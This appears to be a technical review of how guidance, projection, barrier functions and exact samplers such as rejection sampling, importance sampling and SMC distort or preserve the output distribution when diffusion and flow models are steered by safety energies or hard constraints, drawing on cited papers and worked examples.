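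The error can involve more than a loss of spread. In Bradley and Nakkiran's second example, the data form two well-separated clusters and the label identifies one of them, so the composed distribution is nearly identical to that cluster for every λ from 1 upwards. Both guided samplers still shifted the cluster's mean, and DDIM also made its shape lopsided.

They also proved that, in the limit of small steps, each step of the DDPM version is equivalent to a denoising step towards the labelled distribution, followed by a small random move that favours a sharpened version of it, with strength 2λ − 1. This gives some idea of why guidance works as well as it does. The random moves are directed towards a product of the right form, but at each noise level it is the product of separately noised distributions, and the sampler makes only one such move before going on to the next level.

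### How the error grows with the strength

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the composed distribution does not depend on λ. Two classes occupy separate regions, so the classifier's probability for the target class is 1 in that class's region and 0 in the other. Raising 1 or 0 to any positive power leaves it unchanged, so the composed distribution is always the target class's own distribution. The guided samples, however, move towards the part of the target region farthest from the other class as λ increases.

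This changes the relative odds of outputs with the same safety energy, which composition is supposed to preserve. If the two classes were "safe" and "unsafe", a perfect classifier would rate every safe output equally, yet strong guidance would still favour the safe outputs that least resemble unsafe ones. A harmless answer to a delicate question or a robot path through a narrow doorway would become rarer, even though its energy is the same as that of other safe outputs. The covariance identity for capability does not predict this loss, because it describes the composed distribution rather than the sampler's output.

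For two separate intervals on a line, Chidambaram and colleagues proved that almost all samples end up near the outer end of the target interval once guidance is strong enough. As guidance gets stronger, the share of samples that end up elsewhere shrinks exponentially, but the distance to the outer end shrinks very slowly.

They proved a similar result for a Gaussian mixture, a distribution made of several bell curves. With two curves, centred on 1 and −1 and each with variance 1, strong guidance towards the first puts nearly all samples beyond √(λ − 1). The composed distribution also shifts to the right, because outputs farther to the right are more certain to belong to the first curve, but it shifts much less. At λ = 100 it peaks at about 2.5, while √(λ − 1) is almost 10. The theorem holds only when λ is above some unspecified threshold, so these numbers illustrate how differently the two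 grow with λ and don't predict where samples will fall at λ = 100.

Errors in the learned scores make strong guidance worse. Guided paths in the two-interval example swing out beyond the data, where the network has seen few training examples, before they return. Chidambaram and colleagues constructed distributions for which any given score error, however small, sends nearly all samples permanently outside the data if the guidance is strong enough. This matches the distorted images that very strong guidance produces in practice. However, the result shows only that such distributions exist, and doesn't establish how strong guidance must be to cause this in a particular image model.

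Other work on Gaussian mixtures found an effect in the same direction. According to Chidambaram and colleagues, Wu and colleagues proved in 2024 that guidance raises the classifier's confidence in the samples, which approaches 1 as guidance gets stronger, and never increases the samples' entropy, a measure of spread. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) describes classifier guidance as pushing samples away from the classifier's decision boundary, and proposes that classifier-free guidance pushes them away from the boundary between classes in the data.

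However, calculations in one dimension may exaggerate the error for images, which have very many dimensions. For a mixture of two clusters, Pavasovic and colleagues found in 2025 that the overshoot and the loss of variance vanish as the number of dimensions goes to infinity. But real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and the sampler's error in those directions could still be large.

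### Concentration around one output

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact solution for a case where the labelled distribution contains several kinds of output. It models that distribution as a mixture of bell curves whose centres are all the same distance from a common point. The unlabelled distribution is a single bell curve centred on that point, because in practice unlabelled models produce poorer and less detailed samples than labelled ones.

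The guided distribution is then a product of two factors. One is a magnified mixture, in which each curve's centre lies λ times as far from the common centre and each curve has λ times the variance. This exaggerates whatever distinguishes each kind of output. The other factor is a weight proportional to

exp(−((λ − 1)/(2λ))·‖z‖²)

where z is the starting noise from which the sampler reaches the output, measured in standard deviations. The weight is greatest for the output that the sampler would produce from no noise at all, z = 0, so samples concentrate around that single output.

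The weight arises because the sampler starts from noise with too little variance. If the starting noise had λ times its usual variance, the sampler would produce the magnified mixture exactly. Large values are less common in ordinary noise, so outputs that require them appear too rarely.

The concentration is limited because (λ − 1)/(2λ) never exceeds one half. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, however strong the guidance, the weight falls off no faster than a bell curve as wide as one of the original components. The samples therefore can't shrink to a point, unlike the DDIM samples in Bradley and Nakkiran's example, where the labelled distribution has less variance than the unlabelled one. The bound alone doesn't guarantee that each kind of output keeps a useful share.

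They tested these predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, on FLUX.2-klein-base-9B and on two models they trained on ImageNet. For four ImageNet classes and four text prompts, they generated 10,000 images at each guidance strength, up to 12, from the same set of starting noises. Stronger guidance moved the samples along the directions the theory predicts but had no net effect along random ones. The distributions also became skewed back towards the centre, as the weight implies.

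To test the concentration itself, the researchers looked for prompts with two plausible kinds of result, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. They needed to know which kind the sampler would produce from zero noise. Starting from exactly zero badly damaged the images, so they removed only the starting noise's coarse structure, which determines the layout. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then sorted 512 images per prompt by kind at each strength.

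For the five prompts Pfrommer and colleagues highlight, the kind of image predicted from zero noise took a growing share as guidance increased, and the other kind became rarer without disappearing. They kept 29 of 54 candidate prompts after screening, and these five had the largest increases among those that began close to an even split. The test shows that the effect occurs in a large image model, but the highlighted prompts overstate its typical size.

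This theory carries over to a safety classifier only by analogy. It assumes perfect scores and the same covariance for every Gaussian, labelled or not, which Pfrommer and colleagues call unrealistic. It also depends on the unlabelled model being a coarse version of the labelled one. But a developer who adds a safety energy starts from the full-quality base model, and most of that model's outputs are usually safe already.

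### Scorers that read only finished outputs

Many safety scorers accept only finished outputs, so they provide no c_t. To use one during sampling, a developer can draw k completions of the noisy output, average exp(−λE) over them and take the gradient of the logarithm of that average. Practitioners keep k small because each completion takes computation. In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) worked out how a small k affects the samples.

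With k = 1 there is nothing to average, so the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves −λ∇E at one random completion. Many small steps average out the randomness but not the bias. In the bell-curve example, the sampler effectively follows −λ∇(x̂₀ − a)², which is the correct term without its denominator, 1 + 2λv. At λ = 1, the guidance is therefore three times too strong at the start and becomes correct only at the end.

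For a base model with variance s², the exact and one-sample results are as follows, where erfi is the imaginary error function, a standard special function:

| | Exact | One sample |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | s²/(1 + 2λs²) | s²·exp(−2λs²) |
| Fraction of the way to a | 2λs²/(1 + 2λs²) | √(πλs²)·exp(−λs²)·erfi(√(λs²)) |

The exact variance falls in proportion to 1/λ when λ is large, and the one-sample variance falls exponentially. The one-sample mean also overshoots a once λs² exceeds about 0.854. With s² = 1 the formulas give:

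| λ | Exact variance | One-sample variance | Exact mean | One-sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.368 | 0.500a | 0.725a |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.135 | 0.667a | 1.076a |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.002 | 0.857a | 1.261a |

If a = 2 and λ = 1, the mean energy is 0.78 under the composed distribution and 0.16 under the one-sample method. Samples from the one-sample method look much safer than the developer asked for, but they are also farther from the base model, with a KL of 2.88 nats instead of 1.10. An exact sampler at λ ≈ 4 would reach the same mean energy with a KL of only 2.24 nats. Lowering λ would correct the one-sample method's excess strength, but the method would still move samples farther from the base model than their mean energy requires.

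Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, but the whole loss comes from the sampler, because the energy in the example has no errors to exploit. So when a guided generator produces strange outputs with excellent safety scores, a developer can't conclude from the scores alone that the scorer is at fault.

Flow map reward guidance, a deterministic alternative, evaluates the energy at the single output the unguided model would reach from x_t. It never overshoots a, but at λ = 1 and s² = 1 it leaves a variance of only 0.002.

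The closed forms above assume a sampler that adds enough fresh noise to make the finished output independent of the starting noise. Practical samplers add less. When such a sampler uses its exact guidance term, the mean moves too little and the variance stays too large, which partly offsets the error of the one-sample method. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that no practical noise schedule makes the result match the composed distribution.

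### More samples or weaker early guidance

Increasing the number of completions, k, reduces the bias slowly. The sampler gives most weight to the completions with the lowest energy. The largest of k standard Gaussian draws is on average at most √(2·log k) standard deviations from the mean, so extra completions can change the guidance only in proportion to this bound. The bound is about 2.0 for k = 8, and doubling it requires 4,096 completions. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that, for a Gaussian base model and a quadratic energy, no sample moves farther than a constant times √(log k) from where the one-sample method would put it.

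The error that the extra completions must correct is proportional to the distance between the denoised estimate and a, so the number of completions needed grows roughly exponentially with the square of that distance. A few completions may be enough when the base model often produces safe outputs, and far too few when it rarely does.

Their remedy, reward damping, puts the missing denominator back. It replaces λ with a strength that changes during sampling:

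λ_t = λ/(1 + 2λv_t), with v_t = s²σ_t²/(α_t²s² + σ_t²)

v_t is the variance of the clean output given x_t. The schedule starts weak and rises to λ at the end. The schedule is exact for a Gaussian base model with equal variance in every direction and a quadratic energy, and it adds almost no computation. For real models nobody knows the right s, so Dandapanthula and Boffi tune it, with s = 0 meaning no damping. In a two-dimensional test with an energy with two separate minima, damping removed only part of the bias.

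### Why the estimator cannot choose between distant modes

Damping changes the size of the guidance gradient but not its direction, so a second failure remains. Suppose the base model produces two well-separated clusters equally often, one safe with energy 0 and the other unsafe with energy R. The composed distribution puts a share 1/(1 + exp(−λR)) of its probability in the safe cluster. Guidance with any finite k leaves that share at one half, because the energy is constant within each cluster and so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. In a simulation with λR = 5, the correct share was 99.3%, but the one-sample method produced 50.2%.

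A scorer that gives a plain yes or no has this flat shape. A smooth energy provides a gradient, but usually only a local one. Completions drawn from x_t mostly stay in the cluster that x_t is already heading for, so a distant cluster hardly affects the estimate, however safe it is. The exact h_t would include that cluster and could give it an exponentially large influence. However, guidance did shift samples towards one cluster when Dandapanthula and Boffi gave the two-cluster model a smooth reward centred near it.

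The two failures can have opposite effects on variety. In a test on a checkerboard pattern with λ = 10, the composed distribution was concentrated near one point, with a total variance of 0.46. The variance was 1.93 with one-sample guidance and 1.40 with eight-sample guidance, because many samples stayed in distant squares. High variety in the guided samples is therefore not evidence that the sampler is accurate.

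A perfect classifier trained on noisy outputs would not have this problem at λ = 1, because its c_t averages over both clusters. The failure comes from differentiating a scorer of finished outputs. Drawing several complete samples and keeping the best also avoids the problem, because choosing between clusters then needs no gradient.

### Tests on a large image model

Dandapanthula and Boffi also guided FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. Their rewards, none of which was a safety score, were for blue images, brightness inside a circle, a high score from ImageReward (a model of human preferences), and a "yes" from a vision-language model asked whether a sign was readable.

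Undamped guidance often raised the reward by discarding part of the prompt. It brightened the circle by removing the welder the prompt had asked for. Rewarding blue produced flat blue pictures without the artist or the candles, and washed the orange out of a fox's fur. Damped guidance kept these subjects and still obtained high rewards. This fits the theory, because the rewards don't measure the lost content and only a pull back towards the base model would preserve it.

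The evidence for damping here is mostly visual. Each comparison used four images per method, and Dandapanthula and Boffi chose the damping setting separately for different prompts. They also rescaled the guidance gradient to a fixed length, so λ does not mean the same thing as in the formulas. This rescaling is common practice and slightly damps the guidance. They report that damping used an eighth of the guidance computation per step and matched or beat guidance with eight completions, but the damped runs used λ = 100 and the eight-completion runs used λ = 50.

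One test has numerical results. Its prompt described a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER", and the reward came from asking a vision-language model whether "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. The table gives that model's mean probability of "yes" over 20 images, plus or minus two standard errors.

| Method | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| One completion | 0.63 ± 0.10 |
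| Eight completions | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| One completion, damped | 0.83 ± 0.03 |

Ordinary guidance appears to have made the images worse, even by the measure it was meant to improve. Damping prevented that decline, but the damped images were not clearly better than unguided ones. Whether the sign is readable seems to depend largely on the starting noise, which gradient guidance does little to overcome.

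## Do samples collapse at the edge of the safe region?

Gradient guidance makes unsafe outputs rarer but doesn't rule them out. A developer who needs a guarantee, such as that a robot never enters a wall, can use a sampler that moves unsafe samples into the safe set or stops samples from leaving it. These samplers can make every output safe, but many also crowd samples along the boundary of the safe set.

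### A bell curve with a hard limit

Suppose the base model is N(0,1) and only outputs of at least 1 are safe. The base model produces a safe output 15.9% of the time. The exact conditional distribution, given that the output is safe, is the part of the bell curve from 1 upward, scaled up by a factor of 6.3. A developer can sample from it exactly by drawing from the base model and discarding everything below 1.

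Projection discards nothing. It moves each unsafe sample to the nearest safe point, which here is always x = 1.

| | Exact conditional distribution | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples at exactly x = 1 | 0% | 84.1% |
| Mean | 1.525 | 1.083 |
| Standard deviation | 0.446 | 0.262 |
| KL from the base model (nats) | 1.84 | infinite |

Both methods enforce the same constraint and never produce an unsafe output, so the crowding comes from projection rather than the constraint. The KL for projection is infinite because the base model has zero probability of producing exactly 1.

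### What happens near the boundary

For a hard rule, the correct guidance term is the gradient of log h_t, where h_t is the probability that the finished output will be safe. In the example, h_t is Φ((x̂₀ − 1)/√v), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, x̂₀ is the denoised estimate and v is the variance of the possible finished outputs. When x̂₀ is exactly 1, half of the possible finished outputs are unsafe, so the correct term keeps pushing the sample further into the safe region. A method that only checks whether x̂₀ is safe stops pushing once x̂₀ reaches 1.

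**Projection at every step** takes an ordinary sampling step and then moves the result to the nearest safe point. The outcome depends on the noise. When the data distribution is N(0,1), a deterministic sampler with very small steps leaves samples where they started, because the noise has the same distribution. Adding projection puts 84% of them at x = 1.

A sampler that adds fresh noise at each step can spread the crowded samples out again. *Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation* (Luan, Goh and colleagues, 2025) uses projection with Langevin dynamics, which follows the score and adds noise. It cites a 2015 analysis by Bubeck and colleagues of how this procedure converges when the safe set is convex and the log density is concave. The bell curve meets both conditions, so the crowding disappears as the steps shrink. If each step adds noise with a standard deviation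 of 0.1, about 10% of the samples still sit at exactly 1 after the last projection, compared with about 1% for a standard deviation of 0.01. Trained image and robot models generally meet neither condition.

**A penalty gradient** comes from an energy that is zero in the safe set and grows outside it, such as (1 − x)² for x below 1. Following it downhill without noise gradually projects unsafe samples onto the boundary, where the gradient vanishes. A perfect sampler for the composed distribution would not crowd samples at the boundary, but some of its samples would be unsafe. At λ = 100, 12.5% would fall below 1, most by less than 0.1, and at λ = 10,000, 1.3% would.

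**A barrier function** h(x) limits how fast a sample may approach the boundary. In a step of length Δt, the sampler must satisfy

h(next x) ≥ (1 − γΔt)·h(current x)

where γ is a chosen rate. If the model's own step satisfies this, the sampler leaves it alone. Otherwise it adds the smallest correction that does. At the boundary h is zero, so the condition forbids any outward movement. Outside the safe set h is negative, and the smallest correction shrinks the violation by exactly the required factor. The sample therefore approaches the boundary exponentially but doesn't cross it.

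*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) brought barrier functions into diffusion planning. Its proof shows that the correction drives unsafe states to the boundary of the safe region, then relies on the sampler's random noise to carry them inside. Making the smallest correction at each step biases samples toward the boundary, as projection does, but spreads that bias over many steps.

### Projection on faces and robot paths

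Luan and colleagues report a large loss of variety in a test with Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator that works on compressed codes for images. They used two copies to generate pairs of portraits. For each copy, they took two example portraits of one person at different ages, and at every step they projected that copy's sample onto the blends of the two portraits' codes. They measured variety as the average perceptual distance between generated images.

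Projection lowered that distance from 0.75 to 0.06 for one copy and 0.09 for the other. Adding a guidance term that pushed the two portraits in each pair towards different ages raised the distances to 0.11 and 0.13.

Most of this loss comes from the constraint. The allowed set is a line segment between two similar portraits, so even a perfect sampler could produce little variety. The generated images averaged 0.15 and 0.16 away from the examples. If perceptual distance grew in proportion to distance along the segment, evenly spread samples would be about 0.10 and 0.11 apart. The measured distances of 0.06 and 0.09 suggest some additional crowding. This comparison is rough because an exact sampler would not necessarily spread its samples evenly.

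A mild constraint did much less harm. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. Luan and colleagues generated pairs of paths and projected them onto a speed limit, which raised the share of paths that met the limit from 65% to 100%. The average separation between the two paths in a pair fell from 3.2 to 3.0, and the task score fell from 0.93 to about 0.90.

### Local traps in planned paths

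A diffusion planner generates a whole path at once, as a list of waypoints. The waypoints start as pure noise, so neighbouring ones lie in unrelated places. The barrier acts on each waypoint separately and may push one to the left of an obstacle and the next to the right. Later denoising steps pull the two together, but the barrier stops either from crossing the obstacle. The finished path can satisfy the safety rule at every waypoint and still contain a gap that the robot can't cross.

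Xiao and colleagues called this failure a local trap, meaning that a state gets stuck at a constraint. According to *SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025), a later version of Xiao and colleagues' paper formally defines a path as trapped if some waypoint lies exactly on the boundary, h = 0, and is farther than a threshold ζ from the previous waypoint. Yang and colleagues drop the boundary condition, so any jump longer than ζ counts as a trap.

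The broader definition includes paths that a strong early correction has broken away from the boundary, as well as small jumps in paths that still reach the goal. Users choose ζ for each environment, so trap rates from different studies are not comparable.

Xiao and colleagues tested three versions of their method on a maze with two added obstacles. One enforces the barrier throughout, one lets samples violate it early on, and one starts with an enlarged safe set that shrinks to the real one. The planner scored 1.016 without a barrier and between 0.762 and 0.806 with one. The standard deviations were all above 0.7, so the size of the loss is uncertain. They reported that the last two versions could avoid local traps, but showed this only in pictures.

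Yang and colleagues reran all three versions, 100 times each, and counted traps under their own definition:

| Planner | Trap rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no barrier | 0% | 1.572 ± 0.288 |
| SafeDiffuser, barrier throughout | 100% | 1.435 ± 0.502 |
| SafeDiffuser, violations allowed early | 72% | 1.442 ± 0.451 |
| SafeDiffuser, shrinking safe set | 69% | 1.506 ± 0.405 |
| Two-phase flow, no barrier | 0% | 1.632 ± 0.003 |
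| SafeFlowMatcher | 0% | 1.632 ± 0.003 |

The trap rate is a poor guide to lost capability. A faster diffusion sampler with the barrier applied throughout had traps in every run, but scored 1.575, versus 1.565 without the barrier. In other tasks, a barrier can help. When Xiao and colleagues applied joint limits to a robot arm, its reward rose from 0.650 to 0.925, which they attribute to fewer collisions.

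SafeFlowMatcher avoids most traps by separating planning from correction. It first generates a complete path without a barrier, usually in a single step, and then corrects it over many small steps. Neighbouring waypoints are already close together when the correction starts, so the barrier pushes them in similar directions. Traps still occurred in some settings, at a rate of 17% with four correction steps and 13% with a numerical solver and 256 steps. The score stayed above 1.6 in both cases.

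The single planning step reduces the variety of paths, which these scores do not measure. A flow model's velocity at pure noise points to the average of all the paths it could produce, because the noise carries no information about which one to choose. One full step therefore lands on the average path for the given start and goal, whatever the noise was. The correction phase is deterministic, so a perfectly trained SafeFlowMatcher would produce only one path for each start and goal.

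The reported spread in path curvature fits this. Its standard deviation was 1.0 with one planning step and 5.0 with sixteen, compared with 22 for ordinary flow sampling. Yang and colleagues also measured how far the barrier moved the paths, and found a smaller shift with SafeFlowMatcher than with SafeDiffuser. But they compared SafeFlowMatcher with the same two-phase sampler without a barrier, so the comparison would miss any loss of variety common to both.

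### Why samples do not move between separate safe regions

Suppose outputs of at most −2 are also safe in the bell-curve example. The exact conditional distribution puts 87.5% of its probability in the upper safe region and 12.5% in the lower one. Projection moves every unsafe sample to the nearer region, so those below −0.5, the midpoint between the two regions, go to the lower one. The lower region ends up with 30.9% of the samples, about two and a half times its correct share. A penalty on squared distance divides the samples at the same point.

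A local gradient depends on which boundary is closer, while the correct shares depend on how much probability the base model gives each region.

Barrier functions make later correction harder because they guarantee that a sample inside the safe set never leaves it. If the safe set has separate regions, a sample that moves in small steps can't get from one to another without leaving the set. It can change regions only while the sampler still allows violations, which is usually early, when the noise is high.

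### A safe set that tightens during sampling

Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, start with a safe set large enough to contain the initial noise and tighten it until only the real one is left. They replace h(x) with

h̃(x, t) = h(x) + s(t)

where the slack s(t) starts at least as large as the initial violation and falls to zero by the end of sampling. The set where h̃ is non-negative forms a narrowing tube around the sample's path. SafeDiffuser's shrinking safe set uses essentially the same construction, and it left traps in 69% of Yang and colleagues' maze runs. Gadginmath and colleagues did not test their method on a maze.

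At each step the sampler draws noise, calculates where the model would go next, and checks the barrier condition for h̃. If the condition fails, the sampler adds the smallest correction that satisfies it, in the direction of the barrier's gradient. Because the correction comes after the noise, an unlucky draw cannot push the sample out of the tube. The proof of safety requires the exact condition, but the implementation uses a straight-line approximation. Gadginmath and colleagues found no violations in any finished sample.

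They also give a bound on how far the method moves the distribution:

KL(safe‖base) ≤ ½·𝔼[Σ ‖u_k‖²·Δt / g_k²]

where u_k is the correction at step k and g_k is the noise level. Corrections are cheaper when the noise is high, which is their argument for correcting early.

The bound fails when corrections depend on the current noise, as the paper's do. Suppose outputs below 1 are unsafe, and a sampler draws from N(0,1) in one noisy step, then moves every unsafe result to exactly 1. According to the bound, the KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.96 nats. But any distribution that avoids all unsafe outputs has a KL divergence of at least 1.84 nats, and for this sampler it is infinite. The proof wrongly treats the next state as Gaussian even though the noise is already known. This error doesn't affect the safety guarantee, but it undermines the claim that the smallest correction also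 disturbs the distribution least.

### Variety outside the constrained patch

Gadginmath and colleagues tested the method on a model that generates pictures of bedrooms. They required a 50-by-70-pixel patch to match a given picture of a window, and generated 500 images with each of four schedules for tightening the tube. They then covered the patch and compared these images with 500 from the unmodified model to see what happened to the rest of the picture.

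The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different images, fell from 7.35 to between 6.62 and 6.66. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute this loss of about 10% to the constraint, because every image contains the same window and fewer kinds of room go with it. This is plausible, since in another test white pixels at the edge of a patch showing red pillows made the whole room lighter. The four schedules also gave almost the same score, as expected if the constraint caused the loss. But all four use the same smallest-correction rule, so a fault in that rule could produce the same pattern.

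To separate the two explanations, a developer could generate 500 ordinary bedrooms with the base model, take the patch from each, and run the constrained sampler once with each patch. A perfect sampler would bring the Vendi score back to about 7.35, because drawing a patch from the base model and completing it perfectly is the same as drawing a whole image from that model. Any remaining gap would come from the method. Gadginmath and colleagues did not run this test.

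Their FID scores, from 47.09 to 47.22, don't help answer the question. FID has a large upward bias with only 500 images, and they don't compare two sets of 500 images from the unmodified model, so nobody can tell how much of the 47 is bias. KID, which avoids this bias, was about 0.010, with a reported error of 0.002, so the rest of the picture did change, but an exact sampler would also have changed it.

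A further test used two permitted windows, which form two separate safe regions. Each run settled in one region within the first few steps, depending on the initial noise, and some runs ended in each. Gadginmath and colleagues do not report how often the sampler reached each region, or how often the base model would, so the test shows that the sampler can reach both regions but not that it samples them in the right proportions.

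Early correction also wasn't enough to enforce the constraint. The window lost its fine lines when the correction was off for the last 30% of sampling, and the result clearly violated the constraint when it was off for the last 60%. This test used a single starting noise.

In Push-T, where the constraint limited how sharply the planned path could bend, the method did not measurably reduce task success. Over 100 episodes, the mean reward was 0.92 with and without the barrier, while violations fell from 14 to 0 per episode. The mean reward does not show whether the robot still pushed the block in as many different ways. The barriers in all these experiments were exact formulas, and barriers built from learned classifiers were less reliable because the classifiers made errors.

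### Projecting and then adding noise again

Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026), in *Predict-Project-Renoise*, start from a procedure that would sample the exact conditional distribution. At a fixed noise level t, it repeats two moves:

1. Draw a clean output x₀ from the outputs that x_t could have come from, keeping only those that satisfy the constraint.
2. Add fresh noise to x₀ to return it to level t.

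If x_t already has the correct noisy distribution, the first move produces a sample from the exact conditional distribution and the second restores the noisy one, so the correct distribution stays unchanged. Because Gaussian noise can take a sample from any point to any other, no other distribution stays unchanged, and repeating the moves leads to the correct one from any starting point. This is true even if the safe set has several separate parts, although moving between distant parts may take many repetitions.

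The fresh noise prevents collapse. Without it, repeated projection is a deterministic map that carries many different samples to the same few points.

Nobody can make the first move exactly for a large model, so Predict-Project-Renoise replaces the random draw with a single estimate. It adjusts x_t until the denoised estimate satisfies the constraint, then adds noise to that estimate. Changing the estimate through the denoiser helps keep the result realistic. In tests on a chaotic wave equation, adjusting the clean estimate directly left sharp breaks in waves that should have been smooth.

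The single estimate introduces a bias that repetition does not remove. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe bound the total error by one term that shrinks with each repetition and another that remains. The bell curve shows the direction of the bias even without a constraint. Let the base model be N(0,1), with α_t² + σ_t² = 1 for the data and noise weights. Random draws keep the variance of x_t at 1. Always using the average instead, and repeating until the distribution settles, gives

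variance = 1/(1 + α_t²)

which is about one half when little noise is left. In practice the sampler repeats the moves only a few times at each noise level, so it loses less than this. But the bias is again towards too little variety.

Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe compared several methods with an approximate ground truth in two dimensions. They trained models on two distributions and required samples to lie on one of twelve random curves. They built the ground truth by drawing samples from the model, keeping only those near the curve, and moving them onto it with a few small gradient steps.

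To compare a method's samples with the ground truth, they pooled the two sets, linked each point to its nearest neighbours, and counted the links between points from different sets. The share of such links should be 0.5 if the distributions match.

| Method | What it projects | Share of cross-links | Samples that meet the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-Project-Renoise | Noisy sample, through the denoiser | 0.375 | 79.0% |
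| HDC | Denoised estimate | 0.375 | 30.3% |
| CPS | Denoised estimate | 0.373 | 31.6% |
| PDM | Noisy sample directly, at every step | 0.002 | 1.4% |

Projecting the noisy sample directly gave a distribution that barely overlapped the true one. The measure can't distinguish samples crowded into a few places from samples that are spread out but misplaced, so it doesn't show how much of this failure was collapse. Predict-Project-Renoise met the constraint far more often than the others, but its distribution was no closer to the truth than those of HDC and CPS, and all three fell well short of 0.5. Predict-Project-Renoise failed badly when Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe removed the renoising.

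On the wave equation, 82.7% of the method's samples met the constraint, compared with 8.2% for the next best method. This test can't show whether the samples lost variety, because each case had only one correct solution.

A test on a global weather model gives some evidence of lost variety. The researchers fixed the state of the atmosphere at noon and generated 32 versions of the surrounding day for each of four dates. The ratio of a set's spread to the error of its average should be 1. Predict-Project-Renoise had the smallest errors for all five weather variables, but its ratios were between 0.59 and 0.74, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 for MMPS, a method that treats the constraint as an observation and uses no projection. The samples from Predict-Project-Renoise were more accurate on average but too similar to one another, as expected from the bias of the single estimate. Errors in the weather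 model could also have contributed.

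## Can the sampling error be corrected, and at what cost?

Several methods sample from the composed distribution exactly, or as closely as the developer's computing budget allows. They are designed to remove the error that reward damping only reduces. The extra computation they need ranges from about 5% to more than any computer could supply, depending mainly on how often the base model produces outputs with low safety energy.

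### Drawing again until an output is safe

Rejection sampling is the simplest method. For a hard rule, the developer draws outputs from the base model until one is safe. The accepted outputs follow the exact conditional distribution. This takes 1/P(S) draws on average, where P(S) is the base model's probability of producing a safe output. That is about 1.05 draws if 95% of outputs are safe, and 1,000 if 0.1% are.

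For a graded energy that is never negative, the developer accepts an output x with probability exp(−λE(x)). The average number of draws per accepted output is 1/Z. In the earlier example with four possible answers, this is 1.17 at λ = 1 and never more than 1.25 for any λ. The method requires a known lower limit on the energy, which many reward models don't have.

Rejection sampling needs only the energy of finished outputs, so it works with a yes-or-no scorer and samples separate safe regions in the correct proportions. But the acceptance rate can fall quickly as outputs get longer, because the probabilities that each part is safe multiply. If a robot's path has 100 waypoints and each is independently safe 90% of the time, only about one path in 38,000 is safe throughout. With language models, rejecting individual tokens instead of whole texts can avoid some of this waste.

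### Importance weights and effective sample size

In importance sampling, the developer draws N outputs from the base model, keeps them all, and gives each a weight w = exp(−λE(x)). The developer then picks one with probability proportional to its weight. As N grows, the distribution of the chosen output approaches the composed distribution. The method needs no lower limit on the energy, because only the ratios between weights matter.

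The usual measure of how well this works is the effective sample size. If W_i are the weights divided by their total,

effective sample size = 1 / Σ W_i²

The effective sample size is N if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single output has all the weight. For large N, the effective fraction of the draws is close to (mean of w)²/(mean of w²).

Suppose the base model is N(0,1) and the weights are exp(−x²). The mean of exp(−sx²) under N(0,1) is 1/√(1 + 2s), so the mean of w is 1/√3 and the mean of w² is 1/√5. The effective fraction is therefore √5/3, or 0.745. If an output has several independent coordinates and each contributes x² to the energy, the fractions multiply:

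| Coordinates | Effective fraction | Draws per effective sample | Draws per accepted output with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.745 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.230 | 4.3 | 15.6 |
| 20 | 0.0028 | 357 | 59,049 |

The last two columns measure slightly different things. An accepted output is an exact, independent draw from the composed distribution, while the effective sample size describes how accurately the weighted draws estimate averages.

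With 20 coordinates, a batch of 64 draws is far too small. The mean energy is 6.7 under the composed distribution and 20 under the base model. Only about one base-model draw in 420 has an energy of 6.7 or less, so 86% of batches contain none. The normalised weights still add up to one, so the few lowest-energy draws get most of the weight. A developer who picks 64 outputs by weight therefore gets many copies of those few draws. These outputs are less varied than samples from the composed distribution and usually less safe.

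The effective sample size can be high despite this failure because it is computed only from the draws. If a batch contains no output from a rare safe region, the weights may be nearly equal, which makes the effective sample size high.

### Resampling during generation

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) applies the weights gradually. It denoises K outputs, called particles, in parallel. At chosen noise levels, it computes the energy of each particle's denoised estimate and weights the particle by exp(−λ × the change in estimated energy since the previous weighting). It then resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones, and continues denoising. The final weighting uses the energy of the finished outputs, so the errors in the earlier estimates cancel as K goes to infinity.

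Copied particles become different outputs only if the sampler adds fresh noise after copying. *GLASS Flows* (2025) points out that most deployed models use deterministic sampling because it is faster, so SMC loses some of that speed and also needs extra compute to run many particles.

Copies also share every value sampled before they separated. In the example with 20 coordinates, suppose the sampler adds one coordinate at a time and resamples 64 particles after each addition. The expected effective fraction at each step is about 0.745, so the weights no longer collapse. But two finished particles still have about a one-in-three chance of sharing their first coordinate.

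That figure assumes multinomial resampling, which picks each of the K survivors independently. Even if all 64 weights are equal, each particle has a 36.5% chance of disappearing. Systematic resampling avoids this by laying the particles' weights end to end and placing K evenly spaced pointers along the line, all shifted by the same random amount. The number of copies of each particle then always differs from its expected value by less than one.

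*VASR* (Shekhar, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used systematic resampling to reduce the loss of variety. It compared several samplers on generating CIFAR-10 images of a chosen class, with a million network evaluations each and λ = 1. The table gives averages over five runs. The FID values are much smaller than those quoted earlier for ImageNet and are useful only for comparing these methods.

| Method | FID | Log reward | Diversity |
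|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance (DPS) | 0.256 | −0.273 | 0.531 |
| SMC, particles follow the base model (FKD) | 0.241 | −0.181 | 0.517 |
| SMC, particles follow reward gradients (TDS) | 0.418 | −0.043 | 0.486 |
| Tree search (DTS) | 0.180 | −0.301 | 0.540 |
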